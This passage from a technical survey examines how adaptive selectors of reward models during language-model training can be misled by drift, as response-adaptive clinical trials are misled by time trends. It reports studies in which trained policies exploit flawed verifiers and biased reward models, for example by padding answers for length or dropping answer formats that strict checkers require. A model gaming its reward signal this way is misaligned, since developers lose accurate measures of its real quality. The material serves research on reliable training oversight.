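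An agreement rate also leaves out the direction of the errors. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), policies trained against deliberately flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every output. The damage grew with the size of the flawed checker's error, and it grew 2.3 times as steeply when that checker gave too much credit as when it gave too little.

Benchmark rank is the measure most easily confused with reliability, because benchmarks record agreement with trusted labels. But they record it on a fixed set of answers, and the policy may write quite different ones. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2. On some topics, it gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words. For questions about events that never happened, it scored answers with invented details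 2.5 points higher on average, although the language model serving as the trusted judge preferred them only 16% of the time. It scored answers with lists higher on requests for how-to guides, but not on a broad mixture of prompts.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether a judge's accuracy on fixed data predicts how well it trains a policy. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others answered directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs at every model size. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the direct judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Similarly, a judge saved partway through training, at 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. The gold model also answers directly,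 which may have favoured the direct judges, and a small check with another judge was inconclusive (the direct judges' policies won 42 of 80 comparisons). The experiment is better evidence that rankings on fixed data can fail to predict which judge trains the better policy than that direct judges are superior.

### An evaluator that prefers longer answers

Suppose one evaluator in the pool always picks the longer of two answers. The policy learns this pattern easily. After a few batches it has raised the probability of longer answers even on prompts it has not seen, so its margin on new pairs grows and the DPO loss falls, say to 0.13. A second evaluator checks facts. Correct answers differ from one prompt to the next, so the policy predicts these labels poorly and the loss stays near 0.69. With percentiles of −0.70 and −0.50, LASeR's rule gives the length evaluator a score of 1 and the fact-checker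 0.05. Subtracting the batch average, as BayesianRouter does, wouldn't help, because the length evaluator's pairs would still have the lowest losses in the batch.

The length evaluator's reliability depends on what the policy writes. If early answers are terse, the longer of two is often more complete, and the evaluator might agree with a careful reader 70% of the time. Once every answer contains padding, agreement might drop below half, even as the loss keeps falling. High reward doesn't show that the evaluator is reliable either, since training on any evaluator tends to raise the scores it gives.

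Medicine has long had this problem with *surrogate endpoints*, quick measurements that stand in for the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure for strokes or tumour shrinkage for survival. The best-known failure came to light in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The trial randomized only patients whose irregular heartbeats a drug had already suppressed. Patients who stayed on encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those who took a placebo.

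The surrogate had predicted deaths well among untreated patients, but that did not show how changing it with a drug would affect deaths. Length and quality may likewise be correlated in ordinary text but not in text from a policy that has been rewarded for length. Trialists therefore re-examine a surrogate when they move to a new class of drug. The equivalent for reward models is to measure agreement again on the current policy's outputs.

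### Corrupted labels that accuracy barely registers

Even on a fixed distribution, pairwise accuracy can miss large changes in a reward model's scores. Wu trained reward models with two architectures, one with 86 million parameters and the other with two billion, on 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers after swapping the preferred and rejected labels on a random share of them. For the smaller model, accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. It reached chance only at 50%. The average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, halving with about 16% of the labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

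Arithmetic explains much of the contrast. If people prefer one answer 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 2.20 points. If 20% of labels are swapped at random, the answer still wins 74% of the time, but its lead falls to 1.05. Randomly swapping fewer than half the labels weakens every preference without reversing any, so a model with enough data would still rank the answers correctly.

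With finite data, corruption does change some rankings. A model trained with 10% corruption reversed the order of about 11% of the test pairs compared with the model trained on clean labels. Accuracy hardly changed because roughly 6% of pairs became wrong and 5% became right. These reversals matter for selectors like LASeR, whose DPO loss depends only on the order of two answers, not the size of the gap between them. Corruption was also far more harmful on close calls. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, whereas swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact.

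Wu then used the reward models to choose among answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest, either from the first few or from all 64. The clean reward model served as the gold standard. By that standard, the clean model's own choices gained 0.335 points over random choice, while those of the model trained with half the labels swapped gained nothing. Every corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew. This rise in a proxy's own scores is no evidence of improvement, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of any 32 among them. The scores of the model trained on half-swapped labels tended to rise with answer length rather than vary at random, so the length evaluator above is less artificial than it may seem. Choosing among finished answers doesn't change a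 policy's weights, so the experiment can't show how much worse the damage becomes over a full training run.

### Why a fixed reward model loses accuracy

Researchers have long known, by the standards of the field, that heavy optimization against a reward model eventually harms true quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts work first published in 2022, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a policy's score from an imperfect reward model can keep rising while its score from a gold model falls. They called this overoptimization.

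Ackermann and colleagues explain it as a mismatch between two distributions. A reward model learns from answers that the starting policy $\pi^1$ wrote, but training soon uses it to judge answers from a later policy $\pi^i$. Let $\theta^\circ$ be the parameters that best fit people's preferences on the early answers, given unlimited labels, and $\theta^*$ those that best fit them on the later answers. With $\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}$ as the average preference loss on the later policy's answers, it follows from the definition that

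$$\mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^\circ) \ge \mathcal{L}^{\pi^i}(\theta^*)$$

The two sides are equal when the policies are the same, which normally happens only at the first update. More labels on early answers move the reward model towards $\theta^\circ$, the wrong target. Statisticians call such an estimate *inconsistent*, because no amount of data of the same kind will correct it.

The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly. If it could, one set of parameters would fit best everywhere, and we could find it with enough labels. A model that cannot fit everywhere will tend to be most accurate on answers like those it was trained on. Ackermann and colleagues show this in a toy problem where the true reward is a bumpy surface over two dimensions and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The network was accurate near the starting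 policy, but its accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. The inequality does not establish how strongly this limitation affects larger reward models, so that has to be measured.

Their remedy reuses the old labels. It retrains the reward model with each pair weighted by how much more likely the current policy is to write those two answers than the starting policy was:

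$$w = \frac{\pi^i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi^1(y_l \mid x)}$$

If each answer has become twice as likely, the pair counts four times as much. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter policy, a gold model preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary 62.9% of the time after standard training and 73.6% after two rounds of reweighting, averaged over three seeds. When GPT-4.1 nano provided the labels for both training and judging, the rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

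Reweighting accounts for only part of the gain. The method also penalizes distance from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5% with the old reward model still in place, and the full method reached 71.7%. The weights were also nearly uniform, because Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 to keep them from varying wildly. At that power, a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more. The theory of the mismatch is sound under its assumption, but these results support it less strongly than the headline gain suggests.

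Other experiments find little or no loss of accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy on mathematics problems for 100 steps with a judge that estimated the probability that each answer was correct. They compared the judge's estimates with the answer key for all 25,600 of the policy's answers, and the gap between the two stayed stable. The policy did as well as one trained on the answer key. On problems that the starting policy mostly failed, however, the judge's estimates averaged 28%, while only 17% of the answers were correct.

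*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) examines ranking and calibration separately over longer runs. A frozen critic ranked correct answers above incorrect ones equally well throughout every healthy run, but the best cut-off for calling an answer correct moved between 0.33 and 0.64. Ranking declined significantly in only one run, where the policy had almost stopped finishing its answers. A fixed threshold can therefore misclassify answers even when the critic still ranks them well. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), switching to recordings from a different policy changed a fixed reward model's agreement with people by only one to three points.

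A program that checks answers can stop measuring what its designers intended, even in mathematics, where definite answers may make judges harder to fool. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) compares a strict checker, which accepts only answers in a marked box, with a default one that falls back on the last number in the text. When the reward included a term for length, a four-billion-parameter policy stopped boxing its answers in two of three runs. The strict checker then credited 16.5% and 7.7% of answers, while accuracy under the default checker stayed high. Many of the unboxed answers may have been correct, so the gap between the two scores shows a change in what the checkers measured, not necessarily a loss of mathematical skill.

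### Biases that return under optimization

Developers often try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for longer answers, before training starts. They measure how strongly the reward depends on length in a set of audit data, then subtract that effect. The dependence is then zero on the audit data by construction. Suppose a reward model favours length only beyond 400 tokens, and few audit answers are that long. The measured bias will be weak, so the correction will be small. If training then pushes answers past 400 tokens, the correction will be too small and the bias will return.

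Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that no score computed on audit data alone can rule out this sort of failure. They construct four cases with identical audit data, including the true reward of every answer, and vary only the reference policy. In one case the correction succeeds. In the others it succeeds but introduces a new bias, replaces the old bias with another and brings no benefit, or overshoots. Telling the cases apart requires outputs from the optimized policy and measurements of features other than the one the correction targeted.

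A reanalysis of a published length correction, applied to five reward models, found that the original bias returned. On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when answers to all prompts were pooled. But choosing the best of several answers means comparing answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, four of the models penalized length after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger in magnitude than before. On GSM8K, all five corrected models favoured longer answers to the same prompt, four of them more than before.

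In one training experiment, a penalty on length replaced one bias with another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter policy against a leading reward model, with and without the penalty, using four seeds for each setting. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on open factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while the policy's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting policy's level, so the penalty caused the change, which a developer who tracked only length would have missed.

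Testing an evaluator on the policy's current outputs can mislead when the trusted judgement it is compared with covers more than the evaluator is meant to check. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) considers a checker that tests only whether a mathematics answer has the right format, in an audit that counts an answer as successful only if it is also correct. The audit measures how often a successful answer scores above a failed one, counting ties as half. If $q$ is the share of failures that have the right format, a perfect format checker scores $1 - q/2$. Training raised $q$ from 0.16 to 0.96, so the perfect checker's score fell from 0.92 to 0.52, close to chance, although it made no errors. The audit can also rank a worse checker above a better one if the worse one happens to respond to signs of correctness. The remedy is to test the checker on format errors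 and to keep a supply of them after the policy has stopped making any.

### Common, relative and induced drift

A selector compares evaluators that it used at different times, so the comparison depends on how conditions changed in between. *Common drift* moves the outcomes of all arms by the same amount. In training, a steady fall in the loss can have this effect on the selector's scores. If two reward models' average scores rise from 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.8, the second is still ahead by 0.1. Common drift also occurred in trials during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, when death rates among hospital patients fell as care improved, whichever experimental treatment a patient received.

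*Relative drift* changes which arm is better, or by how much. In *RHyVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for it by making copies of the same partly trained policy, training each briefly with a different reward, and comparing them on the actual task, which was to control a simulated robot arm. Early comparisons were unstable or favoured a reward that gave credit for partial progress, while later ones favoured a reward closer to the task itself. Training briefly with the partial-progress reward and then switching to the other gave an average peak success of 0.389, against 0.215 for using the latter throughout, though results varied widely between seeds. Findings from this robot task may not carry over directly to language models.

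The ranking of language-model judges can also reverse. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, a policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge reached a peak rating of 803, well above the peak reached with the untrained version of the same judge. By step 460 its rating had fallen to 501, while the policy trained with the untrained judge was at 542. Relative drift occurred in medicine when the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus arrived. The first Omicron strains largely escaped one antibody treatment, casirivimab–imdevimab, while another, sotrovimab, kept much of its effect. A trial comparing the two treatments across those months would have combined two different results, one from before Omicron and one from after.

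*Induced drift* is a change in the policy caused by the selector's own earlier choices. A change can be both induced and relative, because "induced" describes its cause, while "common" and "relative" describe its pattern. If a selector often picks the length evaluator, every other evaluator will soon be judging longer answers. Raychev and colleagues found that after training with one direct judge, 94% of the policy's outputs at its peak rating began with the same line. An evaluator brought in at that point would mostly be comparing stories with identical openings. Trials seldom have an equivalent, because treating one patient rarely changes the next, though a surgical team can get better at an operation by performing it more often.

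### When the evaluator itself changes

The evaluator may change as well as the policy. A team that uses a company's hosted language model as a judge usually calls it by name, and the company may update the model behind that name during a training run. Batches scored before and after the update would then be recorded under the same evaluator, although different models judged them. A clinical trial has the same problem when a laboratory switches to a new test method halfway through.

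Some training methods change the evaluator on purpose. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses a loop in which developers retrain the reward model on the current policy's outputs and then continue training the policy with it. The selector's earlier choices could therefore affect the evaluators as well as the policy.

Image generators that score their own pictures are an extreme case, because the generator and the judge can share weights. In *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, Chen and Pan (2026) compared a judge that used the generator's changing weights against a frozen copy of that judge. They built a *fixed probe*, a set of good and bad examples chosen before training, and had each judge rescore it at every checkpoint. Since the examples never change, any change in the scores must come from the judge. The shared judge's ability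 to rank good above bad fell to 0.630, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the frozen judge's stayed at 0.812.

A team could run the same test on a hosted judge by resubmitting a fixed set of pairs at intervals, with enough repeats to allow for random variation in its replies. But a steady result would not show that the judge is still reliable on current outputs. In Chen and Pan's study, the frozen judge's correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator drifted, while its result on the fixed probe did not change. They also tried updating the judge on recent pictures, using its own labels. Agreement with the panel recovered briefly after each update, but the peaks fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds because the new labels carried the judge's existing errors.

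## How a time trend misleads an adaptive clinical trial

Common drift, which affects all arms equally, cancels out of a comparison on average if the chance of receiving each treatment stays fixed throughout a trial. Response-adaptive randomization (RAR) changes that chance during the trial, so the drift can be mistaken for a difference between treatments.

### Two identical treatments in two stages

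Suppose a trial compares two equally good treatments, A and B, in two stages of 100 patients each. In the first stage, 30% of patients recover on either treatment. In the second, 50% do, perhaps because nursing care has improved or the later patients are less ill. The trial assigns 50 patients to each treatment in the first stage, then 90 to A and 10 to B in the second. If every group recovers at exactly the expected rate, the results are as follows.

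| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 15 of 50 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Second stage | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Whole trial | 60 of 140 (42.9%) | 20 of 60 (33.3%) |

The treatments are level within each stage, yet A finishes 9.5 points ahead. Most of A's patients entered during the good period and most of B's during the bad one. For two identical treatments, the expected gap between the pooled success rates is

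$$(f_A - f_B)(p_2 - p_1)$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the shares of each arm's patients who entered in the second stage, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates in the two stages. Here $f_A$ is 90/140, or 64%, and $f_B$ is 10/60, or 17%. The difference between them, 0.476, times the 20-point rise gives the 9.5 points.

The gap appears only when the assignment odds and the outcomes both change over time. Without a trend in outcomes, the second bracket is zero. If the odds stay the same, the first bracket is zero, even if the odds are unequal. For example, a trial that gave A to 70% of patients in both stages would have half of each arm's patients in each stage.

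If the trend runs the other way, from 50% down to 30%, A's total becomes 52 of 140 (37.1%) and B's becomes 28 of 60 (46.7%), which puts A 9.5 points behind. The arm that gets a larger share of the later patients therefore looks better than it should when the trend is rising and worse when it is falling.

An adaptive rule can then act on the false lead. Given the totals in the table and no prior preference, Thompson sampling would put the probability that A is the better treatment at about 0.9 and so would assign about 90% of the next patients to A, even though the results within each stage give no reason to favor it.

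A larger trial doesn't remove this bias. With 200 patients, A's lead of 9.5 points is about 1.3 standard errors, too small to be significant in a conventional test. With 2,000 patients in the same proportions, the lead is still 9.5 points but is about four standard errors, which would count as strong evidence in the same test.

### Why the errors average out and false positives still rise

The example doesn't explain why the trial moved towards A in the first place. In a real trial of identical treatments, chance determines which one leads after the first stage, with A ahead about half the time and B the other half. A rising trend then enlarges that lead. Over many trials the average error in the estimated difference between A and B is zero, so checking only the average wouldn't reveal a problem. But the trend makes large false leads more common in both directions, so a statistical test is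 more likely to find a difference that doesn't exist.

Suppose, slightly more realistically, that the trial always gives 90 of the second hundred patients to whichever treatment did better in the first stage. According to a normal approximation, a two-sided test at the 5% level will wrongly declare a difference in about 5% of trials if the success rate stays at 30%, and in roughly 40% if the rate rises from 30% to 50%.

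A fall from 50% to 30% leaves the false positive rate at about 4%. The trend lowers the apparent performance of the arm that was lucky early, so the errors from the trend and early luck partly cancel. The cancellation depends on the size of the fall. A fall from 70% to 30% overcorrects for the early luck, and nearly half of the trials then end in a false positive, usually against the arm that had led.

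### The bias that adaptation causes without any trend

Adaptive assignment can distort estimates even when nothing changes over time. Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, trace this to early bad luck being corrected less than early good luck. A treatment that does unusually well at first is given to more patients, whose results bring its estimate back towards the truth, while one that does unusually badly is given to few further patients, so its low estimate is less likely to be corrected.

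Their formula follows in two steps. Let $N$ be the number of patients who receive a treatment, $p$ its true success rate and $\hat p$ the rate observed in the trial. Each patient on the treatment succeeds with probability $p$, whatever led the trial to assign it, so the expected number of successes, $E(N\hat p)$, equals $p\,E(N)$. The covariance of $N$ and $\hat p$ is by definition $E(N\hat p) - E(N)E(\hat p)$. Putting the first equation into the second and rearranging gives

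$$\text{bias} = E(\hat p) - p = -\frac{\text{Cov}(N, \hat p)}{E(N)}$$

When a treatment that looks good receives more patients, its number of patients $N$ and its estimate $\hat p$ rise together, so their covariance is positive and the estimate is too low on average. If the numbers of patients are fixed, the covariance and the bias are both zero.

In an extreme example, a trial gives a treatment with a true success rate of 50% to one patient, and to three more only if the first recovers. Half the time, the first patient doesn't recover and the estimate is zero. The other half of the time, the trial treats all four patients and the estimate averages 62.5%. Across both cases, the estimate therefore averages about 31%, almost 19 points too low. But pooling all the patients from many such trials would give the correct 50%. The bias comes from giving each trial's estimate the same weight, regardless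 of how many patients it includes.

Realistic rules cause much less bias. Bowden and Trippa simulated 25-patient trials with the randomized play-the-winner rule, which picks each treatment by drawing a ball from an urn. After a success, it adds a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure, it adds one for the other. The estimates were always too low, especially for the worse treatment, and the bias grew with the gap between the treatments. Bowden and Trippa describe the bias as generally small, though Robertson and colleagues point out that it can be larger under rules that shift patients more strongly.

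The estimated difference between two treatments can be too large or too small, depending on which treatment's estimate is more biased. Often the worse treatment's estimate is more biased, which exaggerates the better treatment's advantage. *A burn-in(g) question* simulated trials that began with equal randomization for periods of different lengths. The estimated advantage was mostly too large, and a longer initial period generally reduced the error.

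This bias does not explain the 9.5-point gap in the two-stage example. The trial fixed the patient numbers at 140 and 60 in advance, so the covariance is zero and the formula gives no bias. The whole gap comes from the trend, which breaks the formula's assumption that every patient on a treatment has the same chance of success. A gap due to a trend also stays the same size as each treatment receives more patients, whereas the bias in the formula normally shrinks.

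### How often simulated trials find a false difference

Karrison, Huo and Chappell (2003), in *A group sequential, response-adaptive design for randomized clinical trials*, named drift in patients' characteristics as one of the main reasons trialists seldom used adaptive designs. Their design split each group of patients between two treatments in one of four fixed ratios, chosen according to the results so far. When all success rates rose by 12 points over the trial, the type I error rate was, in their words, "unacceptably high", and the most aggressive rules did worst.

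Twelve years later, the same problem became a prominent argument against RAR as a whole. In *Statistical controversies in clinical research*, Thall, Fox and Wathen (2015) found that a steady trend raised the type I error rate well above its intended level, but their evidence came only from variants of Thompson sampling.

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2017), in *Response-adaptive designs for binary responses*, therefore compared several kinds of rules. They simulated 5,000 trials for each combination of settings. Each trial had identical treatments and 100 patients, who entered in blocks of 10 or 20. Every treatment's success rate began at 30% and rose by between 0 and 24 percentage points over the trial. Patients in the first block had equal odds of getting each treatment, and each rule then updated the odds after every block. No trial could stop early, so early stopping couldn't contribute to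 the errors.

Three of the rules they tested in two-armed trials differ mainly in how far they let the odds move:

- The *power-oriented* rule aims for the fewest failures at a given level of statistical precision. It sets A's share of patients to $\sqrt{p_A}/(\sqrt{p_A}+\sqrt{p_B})$, using the current estimates of the two success rates. Even if A seems to succeed 50% of the time and B 30%, A receives only 56% of the patients.
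- The version of *Thompson sampling* is a softened one, which moves the odds cautiously at first and more freely as data accumulate. In the last of ten blocks, a treatment with a 90% probability of being better would receive about 73% of the patients.
- The *Gittins-based* rule approximates the best solution to the classic bandit problem. It aims to help as many patients as possible, and can reduce a treatment's chance of selection to zero for the rest of the trial.

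Robertson and colleagues give the error rates for two treatments and blocks of 10. The row for equal odds reflects Villar and colleagues' finding that a trend did not affect fixed randomization.

| Assignment rule | Type I error, no trend | Type I error, 24-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| Equal odds throughout | about 5% | about 5% |
| Power-oriented | just above 5% | just above 5% |
| Softened Thompson sampling | about 9% | almost 15% |
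| Gittins-based | about 5% | almost 25% |

The increase from one column to the next is a better basis for comparing the rules than the first column, because Villar and colleagues adjusted the test for the Gittins-based rule to give 5% without a trend but used a conventional test for Thompson sampling. The increase is about 20 points for the Gittins-based rule, 6 for Thompson sampling and close to zero for the power-oriented rule. We would expect this order from the two-stage formula, because when a rule hardly changes the odds, patients in the two arms enter at similar times.

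A change in who enrols has the same effect as a change in care. Villar and colleagues also simulated trials of three identical treatments in which patients with a biomarker had a 60% chance of success and the others 30%. As 200 patients enrolled, the share with the biomarker grew from 50% to 95%, which raised the average success rate from 45% to 58.5%. The Gittins-based rule had a false positive rate of about 17% when the analysis ignored the biomarker.

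Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, found a similar pattern with different settings. Their trials had 200 patients, and the trend raised the success rate from 25% to 50%. A Bayesian rule that updated the odds after every patient had a type I error rate of 7% without the trend and 14% with it. A power-oriented rule had a rate of 2% without the trend and 3% with it.

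They also measured how the trend affected estimates when one treatment was better. With a true advantage of 20 points, the estimate under the Bayesian rule was too high by 2 points on average without the trend and by 7 points with it. Here the error does have a direction, upward, because the better treatment usually becomes the favoured one and a rising trend then makes it look better than it is.

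A rising time trend can look beneficial because it can increase a trial's power. Villar and colleagues gave one treatment a true advantage of 40 points in trials of 150 patients. With the Gittins-based rule and its adjusted test, the power to detect that advantage was 81% without a trend and 98% with a 24-point rise. The test had not become better at telling good treatments from bad ones, because a rising trend pushes the favoured arm's results over the threshold whether or not the treatment works. False positives therefore increase along with power.

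A Bayesian analysis does not automatically avoid this problem. Robertson and colleagues explain that the usual Bayesian models, like the usual significance tests, assume that patients on the same treatment have the same chance of success throughout the trial. *Optimizing a Bayesian hierarchical adaptive platform trial design for stroke patients* reports simulations of a planned stroke trial in which RAR led to "a huge inflation in type 1 error" when response rates changed over time and the Bayesian model ignored the change.

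### How large the trends in real trials are

Simulations show how much damage a given trend would do, but not how often trends of that size occur. Trends have many possible causes. Chandereng and Chappell mention diseases that change, as AIDS did in the early 1990s, and new diagnostic methods that alter who counts as having a disease or how advanced it seems. Hospitals join a trial at different times, and recruiters may informally relax the entry criteria. Patients who have run out of other options may be waiting when a trial opens, so the first to enrol differ from later ones.

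One of the causes they list is deliberate. An investigator who favours a treatment could wait until it is ahead and then enrol healthier patients. Random assignment would still hide which treatment the next patient will receive, but most of the healthier patients would go to the favoured treatment because it is ahead, and their recoveries would extend its lead.

The BATTLE-1 trial in lung cancer, which used RAR, recruited from 2006 to 2009. Villar and colleagues report that its later patients included more smokers and more people who had already received the control treatment. This is good evidence that the patients changed, but it doesn't establish how much their chances of success changed, which is what matters for the error rate.

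In a trial of azathioprine for primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the time trend was more clearly linked to outcomes. The trial enrolled 248 patients over seven years. Berger and colleagues recount that blood levels of bilirubin, a major predictor of survival in this disease, fell steadily among new patients, so those who entered later had better prospects from the start. The trial didn't use RAR, so the trend couldn't distort its results in the way described above.

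Berger and colleagues then simulated trials of two equally good treatments with a similar trend in bilirubin, using several assignment methods that ignore outcomes. When a separate coin toss assigned each patient, an analysis that ignored bilirubin had a type I error rate of about 5%. The rate was 14.5% with a method that tosses a coin until one arm is full and then gives all remaining patients the other treatment, which can leave a long run of one treatment at the end. Any method that tends to concentrate one arm's patients in a particular period is therefore exposed to the same error, whether or not it adapts to results.

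Such trends don't seem rare. Chandereng and Chappell cite a 1987 review by Kalish and Begg, who found that moderate trends in overall outcomes were common in a sample of large cancer trials.

Defenders of RAR reply that only large trends do serious harm. Villar and colleagues conclude that a trend becomes a concern for the more aggressive rules when it exceeds "25%" of the outcome probability, and Robertson and colleagues repeat the figure, but its meaning is ambiguous. If it means 25 percentage points, the threshold is above the largest trend in the main simulations, and at that trend the Gittins-based rule gave false positives in almost a quarter of trials. If it means a relative change, a rise in the success rate from 30% to 37.5% would reach the threshold. The relative reading fits the results better, because Villar and colleagues describe the error rates of the Gittins-based rule and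 Thompson sampling as substantial when the rise is 8 percentage points or more.

On that reading, the reply is only partly reassuring. An improvement of 8 points over several years is not extraordinary, and the 12-point rise that troubled Karrison and colleagues isn't much larger. The reply is much stronger for the power-oriented rule, whose error rate stayed near 5% at every trend tested. Rules that protect the control arm's share of patients also performed well. For the other rules, a randomization test or a regression that includes the trend can limit the damage, usually with some loss of power.

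RAR is most attractive for rare diseases, because the people in the trial may be a large share of everyone who has the disease, which makes treating them well more important. But Villar and colleagues expect that trials of rare diseases will often need more than three years to find enough patients, which leaves time for care and enrolment to change. Time trends are less of a risk in short trials with quick outcomes, except during an epidemic, when the disease and its treatment may change within months.

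Villar and colleagues recommend that anyone planning a response-adaptive trial first simulate the proposed rule under a range of trends. The range is hard to choose because, as Robertson and colleagues observe, researchers have done little to estimate how large the trends in real trials are, even though the case for or against a particular rule may depend on their size.

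## Whether the same bias arises when selecting reward models

A selector that keeps learning while the policy trains works much like a response-adaptive trial, so the error that time trends cause in trials ought to carry over. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The selector's scores rise or fall during training, whichever evaluator is in use.
2. The choice of evaluator depends on earlier scores, so each evaluator's share of the batches changes over the run.
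3. The selector judges an evaluator by pooling its scores from different times, without allowing for when they arose.

If all of these premises hold while scores are rising, an evaluator used mostly late will look better than an equally good one used mostly early, as treatment A did in the two-stage example. We still have to check whether the premises are true of the published methods and whether the resulting error is large enough to matter.

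### Which methods meet the conditions

Every adaptive selector bases its choices on earlier scores, but methods differ in whether a trend can affect those scores. LASeR computes its score from the training loss, which training is meant to lower, so we should expect a trend. BayesianRouter subtracts the batch average from each loss, which cancels any change that is the same for every pair.

Methods also differ in how they treat old scores. BayesianRouter and LinUCB, LASeR's usual rule, both give the first batch as much weight as the latest. The Exp3 version of LASeR keeps running totals too, but it divides each evaluator's score by the probability of selecting that evaluator. If every evaluator's score rises by 0.2, every total gains an extra 0.2 per batch on average, however often the selector uses that evaluator. The shared rise favours no evaluator, although it makes the totals noisier.

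*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) discounts old scores instead. Two language models are trained together. The solver writes code or declines to answer, and the auditor tries to catch the solver's errors. A bandit chooses among eight *reward profiles*, each a table of rewards and penalties for the two models. After the pair has trained for a while with the chosen profile, the bandit receives a score for the value of their behaviour on held-out problems. This score can rise as the models improve, but the bandit uses a version of Thompson sampling that gives old scores less and less weight.

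| Method | Can a common trend reach the scores? | Weight of old scores |
|---|---|---|
| LASeR with LinUCB | Yes | Same as new ones |
| LASeR with Exp3 | Yes | Same as new ones, after division by the selection probability |
| BayesianRouter | No, if the change is equal on every pair | Same as new ones |
| Solver–auditor bandit | Yes | Shrinks with age |

LASeR with LinUCB is the only one of the four that meets every condition without a partial safeguard.

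### Rescaled scores that reach the ceiling

LASeR rescales its raw score, the negative loss, against the 20th and 80th percentiles of all earlier values. Suppose the raw score starts around zero (the starting level makes no difference) and rises by 0.01 with each batch, with added random noise that has a standard deviation of 0.1. The table is for a reward model whose scores make up nearly all of the history. The last column gives the average for a second, rarely used model whose raw scores are always 0.1 lower. The figures ignore chance variation in the percentiles.

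| Batch | Average raw score | 20th and 80th percentiles | Share of scores at the ceiling of 1 | Average rescaled score | Average for the worse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First few | 0.00 | −0.08 and 0.08 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 and 0.20 | 51% | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.09 and 0.41 | 82% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 98% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 200, if the rise stops at batch 100 | 1.00 | 0.40 and 1.03 | 37% | 0.91 | 0.78 |

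Early scores are spread over the whole range. By batch 100, nearly all scores are at the maximum, because the history goes back to the first batch and the current batch beats most of it. A reward model used only on the first 20 batches would average about 0.66, while an identical model used only on batches 81 to 100 would average almost 1.

The ceiling also hides differences between the models. The better model's lead shrinks from 0.31 at the start to 0.11 at batch 50 and 0.01 at batch 100, even though its lead in raw scores stays constant. A selector that first tries the worse model at batch 100 would learn almost nothing about which is better. The last row shows that the lead partly recovers once the trend stops and the history fills with recent values.

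The rise in this example is steep, since it adds one standard deviation of noise every ten batches. A rise a tenth as steep would give the same figures at batches 200, 500 and 1,000, which are well within the length of a real run. One pass through LASeR's 6,750 training questions from GSM8K, in batches of 16, takes about 420 batches, and the main runs had ten iterations.

### How LinUCB can drop a model for good

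Because LinUCB's exploration bonus doesn't grow while a model goes unused, a rising trend can turn early bad luck into permanent exclusion.

Suppose two reward models, X and Y, are equally good, the context is constant, and the exploration weight is 1. Each model has judged three batches. X averaged 0.4 and Y averaged 0.5, a gap that chance could easily produce. X's prediction is 0.3 and its bonus is 0.5, for a total of 0.80. Y's total is 0.875, so the selector picks Y.

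If Y's scores keep averaging 0.5, its bonus shrinks with use until its total drops below 0.80 after seven uses, and the selector returns to X. But if Y's rescaled scores rise as in the table, the growing average makes up for the shrinking bonus. On average, Y's total never falls below about 0.86, and it later climbs towards 1. X stays at 0.80 however long the run lasts, because its record changes only when the selector uses it.

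An ordinary UCB rule would eventually correct this by forcing further trials. With $\alpha = 3$, its bonus for a model tried three times grows from about 1.2 at batch 20 to 2.0 at batch 4,000. In LASeR, the bonus can partly recover only when the context is unfamiliar, which may happen as training changes the policy that encodes the prompts.

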